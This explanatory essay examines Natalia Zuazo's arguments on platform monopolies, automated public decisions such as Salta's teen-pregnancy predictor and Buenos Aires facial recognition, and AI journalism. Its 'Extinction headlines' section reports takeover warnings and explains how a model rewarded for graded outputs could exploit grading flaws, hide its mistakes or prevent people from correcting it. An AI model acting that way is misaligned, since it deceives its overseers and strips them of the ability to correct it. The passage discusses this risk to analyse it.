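# Natalia Zuazo on governing algorithms and artificial intelligence from the Global South

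## Who Natalia Zuazo is, and her case against concentrated technological power

Natalia Zuazo is an Argentine political scientist, journalist and technology policy consultant who writes about who owns the internet and how that ownership affects everyone else. She argues that a few companies hold too much power over data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI), and that citizens and states should be able to question and limit this power. Her books start from Argentina and Latin America and return to them often. Latin America is part of the Global South, the usual name for the countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia, which have less economic and technological power than the richest states.

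Zuazo studied political science at the University of Buenos Aires and has a master's in journalism from Di Tella University. According to *Journalism and Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (Zuazo, 2023), she was then director of SALTO, a digital transformation consultancy, and since 2019 had advised the regional office of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, on communication technologies and AI. She had also worked for the digital rights groups Access Now and Privacy International and for two Argentine public bodies. She therefore writes as a participant in the policy debate. SALTO's stated purpose in 2020 was to "politicise technology" to bring about social change (Linares, Pulleiro et al., *Internet, redes sociales y big data*, 2020).

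Her first book, *Guerras de internet* (2015), describes the physical network of cables and the laws that govern it. In it, she asks readers to think of themselves as citizens with rights online rather than just users, as companies see them. *Los dueños de internet* (2018) is about economics. It examines Microsoft's role in schools, Google's in data, Facebook's in news and Uber's in city transport, then looks at cities that have tried other models. Her manual of technology journalism for UNESCO appeared in 2019, and the 2023 paper, also for UNESCO, applies her questions to AI in Latin American newsrooms.

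### Algorithms, machine learning and generative AI

An algorithm is an ordered set of steps for carrying out a task. Examples include PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998 to sort web pages by relevance, and a rule that rejects every loan applicant below a certain income. In machine learning, programmers give a system many examples instead of writing all the rules themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit the examples. Sebastián Uchitel, a computer scientist whom Zuazo interviewed for her 2018 book, said that a computer needs many examples to learn what a dog is, while a person needs few. Generative AI uses machine learning to produce text, images, sound or video in response to a request, by predicting what would fit the patterns in its training data.

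Zuazo's labels for AI can mislead newcomers. In 2023 she separated "traditional or weak" AI, such as search engines and image recognition, from "general or strong" AI, in which she included neural networks, machine learning and the new generative tools. Most researchers use "general" and "strong" only for a system with abilities as broad as a human's. The division is also odd because modern image recognition runs on the same kind of neural network as the systems she calls strong. In 2020 she had told Linares and colleagues that she preferred to call AI "increasingly automated decisions". That phrase suits her politics because it raises the question of who handed over the decision and to whom, but it describes a program that ranks job applicants better than one that drafts a paragraph.

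### How the winner takes the market

In *De la utopía al monopolio*, the opening chapter of *Los dueños de internet*, Zuazo calls Google, Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta), Apple and Amazon the Club of Five. These companies once had serious rivals. Google shared the search business with Yahoo and AltaVista, MySpace came before Facebook, and eBay took much of the revenue from online commerce before Amazon did. Zuazo writes that half of all internet traffic went to hundreds of thousands of scattered sites in 2007, but to just thirty-five companies by 2014. Her third chapter, *Google y el monopolio de los datos*, ranks companies by stock market value. In 2012 Apple was first in the world, Microsoft fourth and Google fourteenth, with Amazon and Facebook outside the top twenty. In 2017 the Club of Five held the top five places.

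She attributes the change to the economics of platforms, which connect groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and set the terms on which they deal. The hotel chain Hyatt has to build rooms before it can sell more nights, while Airbnb needs only another person to post a listing, which costs the company almost nothing. Zuazo argues that software has become a cheap commodity that programmers anywhere can write, so a platform's value lies in its network of users and the data they leave behind. She says platforms own the "means of connection", much as the industrial monopolies of the nineteenth century owned the means of production.

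Zuazo argues that free online services concentrate the market through a feedback loop. People who use a service leave a record of their searches, locations, purchases and clicks. The company uses this record to improve the service and sell advertising. The better service draws more people, who leave more data. Eventually, a newcomer with few users has a worse product and little means of improving it, and the leading company takes most of the market. Google is her main example. By 2017, seven of its products had more than a billion monthly users each, and Google and Facebook together collected 85% of online advertising spending. Zuazo calls this arrangement data extractivism, in which companies take people's data as a raw material and keep most of the gain.

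The circle combines several mechanisms that economists treat separately. People join a social network because their friends are on it, and would do so even if the company stored no data. A search engine improves as it collects data on which results people click, whether or not those people know one another. The low cost of serving each extra user favours any large digital company, even one with neither of these advantages. Zuazo does not distinguish carefully between these mechanisms, which barely weakens her description of 2018 but matters a good deal for judging whether the same thing will happen with AI.

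Zuazo's evidence also does not fully support the word "monopoly". Stock market value measures how much investors expect a company to earn, not its share of any particular market, and the Club of Five do compete with one another. In the 2020 interview, Zuazo described Microsoft as a great competitor of Amazon in cloud computing, which means renting out computing power and storage over the internet. Her advertising figures are much better evidence because they show how companies share a single market. Some of her larger numbers are unreliable. *De la utopía al monopolio* opens with the claim that half of the world's people are connected, at that very moment, to one of the five companies, but a few pages later it reports that 57 per cent of the world is offline, which would leave at most 43 per cent connected to anything.

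### Finance, faith and an absent state

Zuazo thinks three forces sped up this circle. The first is economic: financial capital funds the growth of platforms, and that growth widens inequality. She draws on the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who holds that inequality results from policy and not from inexorable economic laws. She adds that, paradoxically, platforms flourish in deregulated economies whose defenders distrust central planning, yet each platform is itself a market centrally planned by computers, and few people object.

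The cultural force is techno-optimism, the belief that more technology brings social progress, so any harms can be dealt with later. Her Argentine example is President Mauricio Macri's campaign promise of a nation of 40 million entrepreneurs. She finds the promise hollow, partly because its heroes, Mark Zuckerberg and Steve Jobs, started with money from family or friends. But she is not against technology. She told Linares and colleagues in 2020 that provinces such as Formosa and Chaco, where she put internet penetration at still about 30 per cent, would benefit from more technology, provided that officials asked from the start which personal data were at stake and where they would be stored.

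The third force is the political idea that the state should withdraw and leave the technological future to entrepreneurs. Zuazo counters it by citing the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who traced the internet, satellite positioning, the touchscreen and the voice assistant in Apple's iPhone to public funding. These examples show that states can take technological risks, but not that any given state would do it well. They also come from the United States, whose government had a research budget that no Latin American government could match. Zuazo's own example is smaller and comes from Argentina. She said in 2020 that public bodies under Macri had bought data storage abroad without first checking whether the country already had the capacity.

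### The comparison with empire

In her 2018 book, Zuazo compares the Club of Five with the colonial powers. Between 1876 and 1915, she writes, about half a dozen countries took possession of a quarter of the world. They had a technological lead, needed raw materials such as Congolese rubber and South African gold, and wanted new customers. British merchants asked what would happen if each of China's 300 million people bought a single box of nails. Zuazo sees the same reasoning in Zuckerberg's Free Basics, which offered people in poor countries a free but limited internet connection that included Facebook. She also finds the rhetoric similar, with technology companies presenting their expansion as a gift to the needy, much as King Leopold II of Belgium presented the conquest of central Africa in 1876 as a crusade worthy of an age of progress.

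She also lists ways the Club of Five differs from the colonial empires. It rose without violence, and it accumulates data rather than territory and gold. Colonial schooling never changed how most Africans and Asians lived, whereas the new companies have near-universal consent, and she writes that everybody dreams of an iPhone. The old powers fought each other for profit, but she thinks the giants of Silicon Valley are joining forces at the top.

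The absence of violence weakens the comparison more than Zuazo allows. Unlike Leopold's subjects, a Facebook user can decline to take part by closing the account, though not without some loss. Data also differ from rubber because a person can still use information about their movements after a company copies it. The person instead loses privacy, bargaining power and the profit that others make. The numbers are also less comparable than Zuazo suggests. She compares the half of humanity who lived under the imperial powers with "half of our daily actions" under the Club of Five, but offers no measure of those actions.

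The defensible part of the colonial comparison is that poorer countries supply a raw material cheaply, while companies in richer countries turn it into something valuable and set the terms of the exchange. One can accept this without believing that a search engine resembles the Congo Free State, and this is the part of the comparison that Zuazo uses in her later work on AI.

### Who is to blame

Although Zuazo describes the companies in imperial terms, she does not put all the blame on them. She writes in 2018 that the Club of Five does what it has to do, which is make money for its investors. She quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who says executives are practising capitalism as business school taught it to them. She argues that governments share the responsibility because they admire Silicon Valley, copy it and hire it to perform public functions, as do users, who hand over their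 time, habits and data.

This may be too generous to the companies. The same chapters describe them lobbying governments, courting journalists and moving profits to tax havens, so they also spend money to shape the rules they play by. Zuazo also wavers on how much choice users have. She writes at one point that platforms dominate because "we, the users, choose them", but at another that people are almost obliged to use them, as when an Argentine commuter tops up a travel card through MercadoPago, the payment system of the online marketplace MercadoLibre. In an interview with Tripodi (2018) for the Buenos Aires magazine *Revista Ñ*, she took the second view. A shopper who dislikes a piece of clothing can buy another brand, she said, but digital platforms offer no such variety, so the state should create alternatives. If she is right, users bear little of the blame, and governments have most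 of the duty to act.

### Data or algorithms?

*Google y el monopolio de los datos* contains two different explanations of Google's advantage, four pages apart. Zuazo first writes that data no longer generate the value. The stage of extraction is complete, she argues, and profit now comes from the algorithms that analyse highly personal data and turn them into services. Her evidence is Google's 2017 announcement that it would stop reading the contents of Gmail messages to personalise advertising, which she takes to mean that the company already knew enough. She later writes that Google owes everything it does to data, that its algorithms, chips and AI companies would be nothing without them, and that European regulators should concentrate on data as Google's "most valuable asset".

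These claims can be partly reconciled by distinguishing the value of all the data a company holds from the value of one more piece. A company's data can be indispensable to it even if adding more is worth little. Zuazo comes close to saying this when she remarks that each additional piece of data is worth less compared with what the big companies already hold. On this reading, Google's business depends on the records it has accumulated, and its skill in using them determines how much more it earns.

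Even with this reconciliation, the claim that extraction is over does not hold, because Google gave up one source of advertising data but kept collecting search histories, locations and viewing habits. The same chapter reports that DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, obtained access to the records of 1.6 million patients of Britain's National Health Service, which suggests that Google did not have all the data it needed. The chapter also describes a third ingredient, computing power, which neither answer takes into account. In 2016 Google introduced its own machine-learning chips, which Zuazo reports were up to thirty times faster than earlier servers.

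How a government can weaken a dominant company depends on which answer is right. If the company's advantage comes from data, the government can give others access to that data, an idea Zuazo takes from the writer Evgeny Morozov. If it comes from algorithms and the engineers who write them, shared data would help a rival in Buenos Aires only if it could hire such engineers, and Uchitel told Zuazo that his best students left for Google, Facebook and Microsoft. If it comes from computing power, the rival needs chips, electricity and a great deal of money before the data are useful.

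The answers also imply different winners in AI. If a large store of user data were decisive, the companies with the largest search engines and social networks should have led the field, and a company with neither should have had little chance.

### From platforms to artificial intelligence

By 2023 Zuazo had extended her argument to AI. She writes that very few companies can create large-scale AI systems, and names the Club of Five along with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The United States and China dominate the technology globally, and their rivalry and a growing flow of capital speed up the release of new products. Zuazo's work had been giving China more attention for some time. The 2018 book lists Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba among the great platforms, and in 2020 she singled out the equipment maker Huawei as a company whose presence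 would keep growing.

The raw material has changed too. In 2018 it was the data that users left on a company's own service. By 2023 it also included the work of artists, musicians and writers, gathered from wherever companies could find it. This widens the moral complaint, since companies may use a novelist's work even if she has never opened an account with them. It also weakens the circle described in 2018, because a company that can train its models on material from the open web does not need a billion users before it begins. Following the researcher Kate Crawford, Zuazo adds minerals, water and energy to the list of what AI extracts.

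Zuazo takes her figures for the cost of entry from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, which estimated that ChatGPT cost $3 million a month to run and that PaLM, a Google language model, cost $10 million to $20 million to train. These sums are weak evidence that only giants could compete, because any well-financed start-up could have raised them. They were a much higher barrier for a public university in Latin America, which may be the comparison that matters most to Zuazo. The cost of training the most advanced models has since risen far beyond them.

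### The position in late 2026

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only Google belongs to the Club of Five. Anthropic, which Zuazo's 2023 list does not mention, and OpenAI both reached this position without a search engine, a social network or a phone system to supply them with data. This counts against the second answer in her Google chapter, at least for the period in which they caught up. It counts less against her broader thesis, because Microsoft financed OpenAI and supplied it with computing power, and Amazon and Google did the same for Anthropic. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, and RedUsers, a technology news site, reported that it had developed a line of five models of its own, called MAI, partly to reduce that dependence.

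A defender of the market would call all this competition. Newcomers have overtaken most of the companies that Zuazo thought unassailable, and the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply. Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run on suitable machines. The best of these trail the leaders by only some months, so a company that raised its prices too far would soon lose customers to a cheaper substitute. Switching language models is also easier than leaving Facebook was, because a business that switches doesn't lose its connections to other users. Zuazo's own 2023 paper gives this view some support, since it praises open source software as a way to spread knowledge and adapt tools to local needs.

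In her 2018 book, Zuazo answers the point about prices by citing Jonathan Taplin, an American critic of the technology companies. He objected that regulators in the United States had come to tolerate any monopoly that did not charge consumers more, a test that services funded by advertising pass automatically. The objection works well for web search but is weaker for AI, because businesses commonly pay for AI by the amount they use and so save money when its price falls. Still, prices can fall while a market stays concentrated, either because the technology is getting cheaper for everyone or because investors are covering losses in the hope of later dominance, as they did when Uber's early fares were low.

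Several kinds of figures would help to decide between the two readings. For computing power, the key figure is the share of advanced chips and data centres that the older giants own, compared with the share AI developers own. A newcomer that rents nearly all its capacity from Microsoft, Amazon or Google is competing with its own suppliers. For investment, we would need to know how much of the newcomers' money comes from those same companies and how much returns to them as payment for cloud services. Market share needs to be measured by both revenue and use over several years, because a lead that changes hands every few months is not the kind of dominance Google had in search. Prices are more informative when the sellers' costs are also known. If the giants' share of computing power is high and rising, Zuazo's thesis holds in an altered form, with control of infrastructure taking the role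 she gave to control of user data.

Her other claim is about countries, and none of these figures would settle it. A ministry in Buenos Aires can now choose among several capable suppliers and may get a good price, but nearly all of those suppliers answer to shareholders and governments in the United States or China, as they did when she made the point in 2023.

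## How Zuazo wants automated decisions to be questioned and overseen

A public body that uses an automated system has to decide how far to rely on its output, whoever supplies the system. Zuazo's main example comes from the public schools of Washington, D.C. In *Google y el monopolio de los datos* she retells a case from *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), in which the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil criticizes the models that governments and companies use to rank people. Michelle Rhee, then head of the city's schools, hired the consultancy Mathematica Policy Research to help build a teacher rating called IMPACT. Half of the score came from pupils' results in reading and mathematics, and the opinions of principals and parents counted for much less. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher with excellent reviews, scored very badly in 2011 and was listed for dismissal along with about 200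 others. She asked how the formula worked, but nobody could tell her.

Zuazo objects that chance has too much influence on the results of a small class. If three pupils out of 25 each score 20 points lower than they would have in a normal year, because their families moved or snow closed the school, the class average falls by 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4 points. Among 1,000 pupils, the same loss would lower the average by 0.06 points. The teacher did nothing to cause the 2.4-point fall, but she could lose her job over it if she was already close to the cut-off.

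She also writes that IMPACT ignored pupils' social and economic backgrounds, which pushed teachers in poor neighbourhoods down the ranking. This is wrong about the part that Mathematica calculated. *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC* (2012), Eric Isenberg and Heinrich Hock's technical report for the firm on the 2011–2012 school year, describes a model that predicts each pupil's score and credits the teacher with the difference between the prediction and the result. The prediction used earlier test scores, eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches (a rough sign of poverty), command of English, special educational needs and attendance. Her complaint is still partly right, because none of these captures an eviction in the middle of the year. The prediction can also be wrong if earlier test scores are false. O'Neil reports Wysocki's suspicion that her pupils' previous school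 had inflated their marks by altering answer sheets. Inflated marks raise the prediction, which makes the next teacher appear to have failed.

There is also good evidence that IMPACT improved teaching. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff, in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2013), compared teachers just above the cutoff for an acceptable rating with those just below it, who faced dismissal unless they improved within a year. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, and the threatened teachers who stayed improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Dee and Wyckoff measured improvement with IMPACT's own score, which is a poor test of whether the score is accurate. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (2017), by Melinda Adnot, Dee and colleagues, used pupils' results instead. When low-rated teachers left, achievement rose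 by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. IMPACT therefore seems to have helped pupils on average, contrary to what Zuazo suggests, though it may still have been unjust to Wysocki.

### Errors that specialists cannot explain

Zuazo calls such systems black boxes, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but not the reasons for a decision. IMPACT was more of a black box to Wysocki, the teacher, than to Mathematica's statisticians. They could say what each variable contributed, but she never received that information in a form she could use.

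The computer scientist Sebastián Uchitel told Zuazo that when a neural network makes a mistake, even specialists find it very hard to work out why. They can train it further, but they risk passing on their own prejudices. He worried as much about the people who rely on these systems, because once you believe a system, he said, you go blind. A program that profiles murder suspects will flag some people wrongly, and investigators often ignore this. An insurer has little reason to correct errors like these, since it makes money even if it turns some customers away by mistake. He also gave an example that did not involve machine learning, in which a single equals sign had left electronic voting software open to attack.

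Uchitel's alternative is software that reasons from written rules. He described a British police program that uses data but reaches its conclusions by applying rules. If a person was near the scene, had a business in common with someone else involved and stood to gain from the crime, the program draws a conclusion that anyone can follow. A suspect could then dispute a particular rule. Uchitel thought this approach would take longer and produce fewer errors, though he conceded that no system removes the risk of error.

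Simple rules are sometimes as accurate as more complex programs. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well. Uchitel's experience suggests that simple rules are harder to write for images. In London he watched researchers build a program to detect tumours in X-rays. They asked many doctors what they looked for, but the program kept making errors. The researchers then filmed the doctors' pupils and discovered that the doctors were looking at many more things than they had mentioned.

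Uchitel concluded that it would be risky, almost extreme, to show a system millions of images and then let it decide who has cancer. The story can also support the opposite conclusion, because if doctors cannot state their rules, a program that learns from examples may work better than one that follows instructions.

MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested this by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. False alarms were almost equally common, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, and radiologists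 did 44% fewer readings with AI. The higher count might only mean that doctors in the AI group were finding harmless tumours, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. They reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

These results are evidence against Uchitel's doubt that programs trained on images could be useful soon. They do not address his objection to letting software decide, because radiologists still made every decision to call a woman back. The trial also took place in one country, and in 2023 Zuazo advised asking how a medical system performs on patients of other ages and in other places.

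### Salta's list of girls

In March 2018 Microsoft and the Ministry of Early Childhood of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, presented a platform to predict which children would leave school and which girls would become pregnant. On 11 April the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that it could identify, by name and address, girls "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy five or six years in advance. Congress was beginning hearings on legalising abortion that week, which Urtubey opposed, and the press immediately linked his remarks to the hearings, as Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio recount in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (2023).

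Zuazo, one of the journalists who investigated the system, published a post about it on 21 April and returned to it that November in a report for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. Zuazo (2018) wrote in *Algoritmos y desigualdades* that the program's code had appeared online, and that it had entries for age, ethnicity, schooling, neighbourhood, disability and country of origin but none for contraception or sex education. She concluded that the model reproduced a prejudice that ties pregnancy to poverty, and even to the supposed promiscuity of certain ethnic groups. She also objected to the opaque way the province had brought in CONIN, a foundation with strong links to the Catholic Church. Its founder, Abel Albino, campaigned against abortion and contraceptives.

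In 2023 Zuazo wrote that public criticism had forced a review of the program's use. Global Voices' *Decolonising AI* (2020), however, reports that the platform stayed in use in Salta and spread to La Rioja, Tierra del Fuego and Chaco, and to La Guajira in Colombia.

### From questions to a procedure

Zuazo's 2023 paper lists questions for journalists to ask the makers of an AI system. A table adds questions based on the ethical principles that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. An agency could also work through the main questions in order before it switches a system on.

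| Step | What the agency must answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Is the tool proportionate to its aim, and could it do harm? |
| Data | Where do the data come from, and did people consent? |
| Test | Did the makers test it in the setting where officials will use it? |
| Errors | How many false positives and false negatives does it produce? |
| Affected groups | Does it work as well for one group as for another? |
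| Appeal | Can people learn the reasons and ask someone with the power to change the decision? |
| Responsibility | Which person or body answers for the result, and who monitors it? |

Salta's ministry never clearly explained what its predictions were for. When an interviewer asked the official in charge what would follow a prediction, he spoke of "family strengthening" and a "human approach". Asked about contraceptives, he said only that the ministry gave the results to the relevant departments, as Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda report in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (2023). Predictions can serve policy without naming anyone. El Cronista's *¿Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas?* describes another machine-learning project, in a neighbouring country, that mapped access to effective schools. Such a map can guide spending without encouraging officials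 to watch individual girls, as a list of them does.

The data came from a survey of almost 300,000 people in low-income parts of the provincial capital in 2016 and 2017, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. Heads of household gave consent for minors, although a girl may have good reason to hide a pregnancy from that person. Interviewers collected no data on boys, men or sexual violence. Because the survey covered only poor areas, the model had no data on whether girls in richer areas were at lower risk. This makes it hard to accept Zuazo's 2023 summary as it stands, in which she writes that the model gave virtually the same result whatever its training data and that it singled out poor and Indigenous communities.

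The University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory published a more precise critique in July 2018. According to Hagerty and colleagues, the laboratory found that the developers had evaluated the model on data they had already used to train it. The program was a set of decision trees, each of which corrected the errors of the one before, and a model like that can fit its training data very closely but fail to predict outcomes for new people. The laboratory also judged that the data could not show whether a girl would become pregnant in the future. The survey was two years old in 2018, so nobody could have used it to check a five-year forecast.

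The ministry claimed an accuracy of almost 90%, which would mean little even if the test had been sound. If 100 girls in 1,000 will become pregnant, a program that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate but identifies none of them. A program that identifies 90 of the 100 but also flags 90 of the other 900 is also 90% accurate, yet half the girls it flags will not become pregnant.

Zuazo's own example of how automated decisions affect groups is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it was about equally accurate for black and white defendants but produced twice as many false positives among black defendants. The company behind it replied that a high score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both statements can be true, as an example with two groups of 1,000 people shows. Suppose 500 people in the first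 group and 300 in the second will reoffend. In each group, the program flags 60% of future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 40%, and 120 of the 700 in the second, or 17%. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that an imperfect program cannot equalise all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Asking whether a program treats groups equally is therefore too vague, and an agency has to say which error rate it chose to equalise and defend that choice.

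Salta published no technical report that would allow such a comparison for Indigenous girls. A survey about hot water and school attendance also cannot replace asking the girls themselves. *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* (2026), a United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) study of unintended teenage pregnancy in Salta, starts from the observation that statistics miss what adolescents experience and how they understand a motherhood that most did not choose.

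Pedace and colleagues note that the ministry also disclosed no protocol for handling cases and no plan for follow-up. A girl whom the program listed by mistake therefore had no visible way to get off the list. Responsibility was split among Microsoft, which supplied the technology, several organisations that gathered data, and the ministry, which received the names. In September 2018 the World Wide Web Foundation urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the program's effects and explain how the model related to the causes of teenage pregnancy, but the ministry did none of this. Zuazo had proposed that civil society, universities and regulators audit automated decisions. In Salta, civil society and universities did so, but only after the launch and without the power to make anyone act on their findings.

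### Faces in Buenos Aires

In the city of Buenos Aires, judges had that power. From 2019 the city compared the faces of passers-by on its cameras with a national register of fugitives, and police stopped people when the software reported a match. That year the software correctly recognised Guillermo Ibarrola, but he spent six days in custody because someone had mistakenly entered his identity number on another man's warrant in the register.

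The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, a digital rights group, brought a collective action. A judge suspended the system in April 2022 after finding that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people who were not fugitives. That September, another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled it unconstitutional. Zuazo cites two of the grounds, the false positives and the need for an impact assessment (a study of whom a system may harm and how).

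An appeals court upheld the ruling in April 2023. The judges objected to how the city had introduced facial recognition but did not outlaw the technology. They left room for a restart once the oversight bodies required by city law were working and the city had studied the effects on personal data and on different groups of people. Zuazo presents the case mainly as one about false positives, but it is better evidence for assessment before use, because a test of the software's accuracy would not have found the error that led to Ibarrola's detention.

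### The limits of disclosure

In most of her questions, Zuazo asks for what specialists call algorithmic transparency, which means disclosing that an automated system is in use, what data and rules it relies on, and how often it errs. In *Hacia una transparencia algorítmica en el sector público de América Latina*, González Mejía and Chan Chan (2024) did not find this concept in the region's legislation, though they think existing rights to privacy and to the correction of inaccurate information could support it. They also concede that the public, and even the officials who use these technologies, cannot always understand them. For example, a patient would learn nothing from seeing the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

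Zuazo's table already asks for reasons as well as technical information, and European law has moved in the same direction. At a 2018 forum where Zuazo also spoke, Alejandro Delgado of Colombia's communications regulator praised the European rule that companies must be able to explain the logic of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data. It said that a mathematical formula would not be enough, but that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

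Under the same judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston, ruling on teacher ratings much like Wysocki's, accepted that the supplier could keep its formula secret. But he let teachers go to trial on the claim that the school district could not fairly dismiss them over scores they had no way to check, and the district settled.

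Gaming is a real problem where people control what goes into a system. A teacher who knows that tests make up half her rating has a reason to drill her pupils for them or change their answers. A girl in Salta could hardly change her ethnicity to influence a system's result. Tax and welfare agencies have a stronger case for secrecy, but they can publish the factors and error rates and let only auditors see the exact thresholds.

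Zuazo says less about how well people decide without a machine. Mathematica defended IMPACT as a way to reduce human bias, and principals do have favourites. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used New York City court records to compare judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. It estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more crime. This was a simulation, and real judges might ignore the algorithm or follow it badly. Still, it gives a reason to add to Zuazo's list the question of whether a system does better than the procedure it would replace.

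### Audits and appeals

Amsterdam asked that question and most of Zuazo's. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun (2025), follows the city's attempt to build a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, tested it for bias, and consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and advocates, which opposed the plan. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look, and the city dropped it. Tests on past data had missed the new bias, which is a strong reason to keep auditing a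 system after its launch.

No single applicant could have seen that pattern in her own letter. An audit of averages would probably have missed one wrong identity number, which Ibarrola could have pointed out in minutes to an official willing to check it. That official needs the authority to overrule the system and enough time to look at the file, or Uchitel's warning about blindness will apply to the official too. Auditors need access to the records. The laboratory in Buenos Aires could expose the flaws in Salta's model because part of the material had reached the internet, but only a regulator, a legislature or a court could have forced the ministry to hand over the rest and stop using the list.

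## Generative AI, journalism and work

Zuazo was one of the journalists who helped expose Salta's program. In her 2023 paper for UNESCO, she argues that such reporting is uncommon. She writes that most AI news lists new products or explains what they will soon do for us, and that most of it begins as company marketing. Readers hear less about workers whose trades are changing or applicants whom hiring software may treat unfairly.

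She also blames the way people find news online. Search engines and personalised feeds favour keywords, so news outlets put "artificial intelligence" in the headline and drop the more exact terms that would tell readers what a system does. She quotes the science journalist Federico Kukso, who finds the same exaggeration in coverage of the Human Genome Project since the early 1990s and says the promised revolutions rarely come. She recommends ordinary reporting. Someone writing about a tool that helps treat a disease should talk to doctors, bioethicists and patients as well as the seller, and ask the seller about data and errors.

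Zuazo offers no count of stories, but J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles from six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60% dealt with industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, about twice the share from universities. This supports her claim about where stories start, but starting with industry does not make a story false. Kukso's rule has also become a poor guide to AI, which has improved faster since 2023 than many sceptical reporters expected.

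Zuazo's non-standard use of "strong AI" works against her advice to reporters. A reporter who copied it and called ChatGPT "strong AI" in 2023 would have announced the kind of breakthrough that she tells reporters to doubt.

### Extinction headlines

Zuazo also criticizes what she calls the science fiction narrative. Her examples from 2023 are headlines saying that AI could cause human extinction or asking whether it will leave us unemployed. Both present AI as acting alone and leave out the people who build it, buy it or profit from it. Zuazo thinks that such headlines hide human responsibility and discourage people from acting, especially in Latin America, which already lags in technology. She was blunter in 2018, writing in *Los dueños de internet* that the big companies describe the future in ways designed to make them more money.

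Some of the people now giving the gravest warnings have reasons unrelated to marketing. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". At the same event Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern neural networks, said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it. Forbes Australia reported both warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers.

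The worry starts with training, in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well with a human judge or an automatic test. An output that only looks right can score as well as one that is right, so the model may learn to exploit flaws in the grading. This is a small problem when the model writes a summary that an editor will read, but a large one when it carries out long tasks that nobody can check in full, because a model that pursues high scores could gain by hiding its mistakes or preventing people from correcting it. A company may enjoy the publicity of a frighteningly powerful product, but that doesn't affect whether this argument is sound.

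A full account of the warning answers much of Zuazo's objection, because it includes the developers who choose what to reward and the executives who choose when to release. But Christiano and Hinton fear systems that do things nobody chose, and a headline with AI as the subject of the verb would describe that outcome accurately. The people who built the system would still be responsible, much as an owner is responsible for a dog that bites.

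Zuazo criticises a way of describing these outcomes but does not estimate how likely they are. Her criticism would be equally valid whether the chance of extinction were one in ten or one in a million, so it is no reason to think the risk is low.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effects of alarming headlines about AI in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published as *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation, which remained their greater concern throughout. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether readers felt powerless, so that part of Zuazo's claim remains open.

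### Whom she interviewed

For the second half of the paper, Zuazo and her researcher, Gala Cacchione, mapped AI projects in Latin American media. In May 2023 they interviewed digital editors, heads of innovation and technology journalists. They used purposive sampling, choosing people whose cases illustrated the range of uses, from fact-checking to video. Zuazo says the selection is not exhaustive. It also cannot show how often such projects fail, because she looked for the most advanced ones. Most of the evidence of success comes from the people who built the tools. For instance, the developers of Smart Story, an Argentine program that rates headlines, guarantee "80% of success", but Zuazo does not explain what counts as a success.

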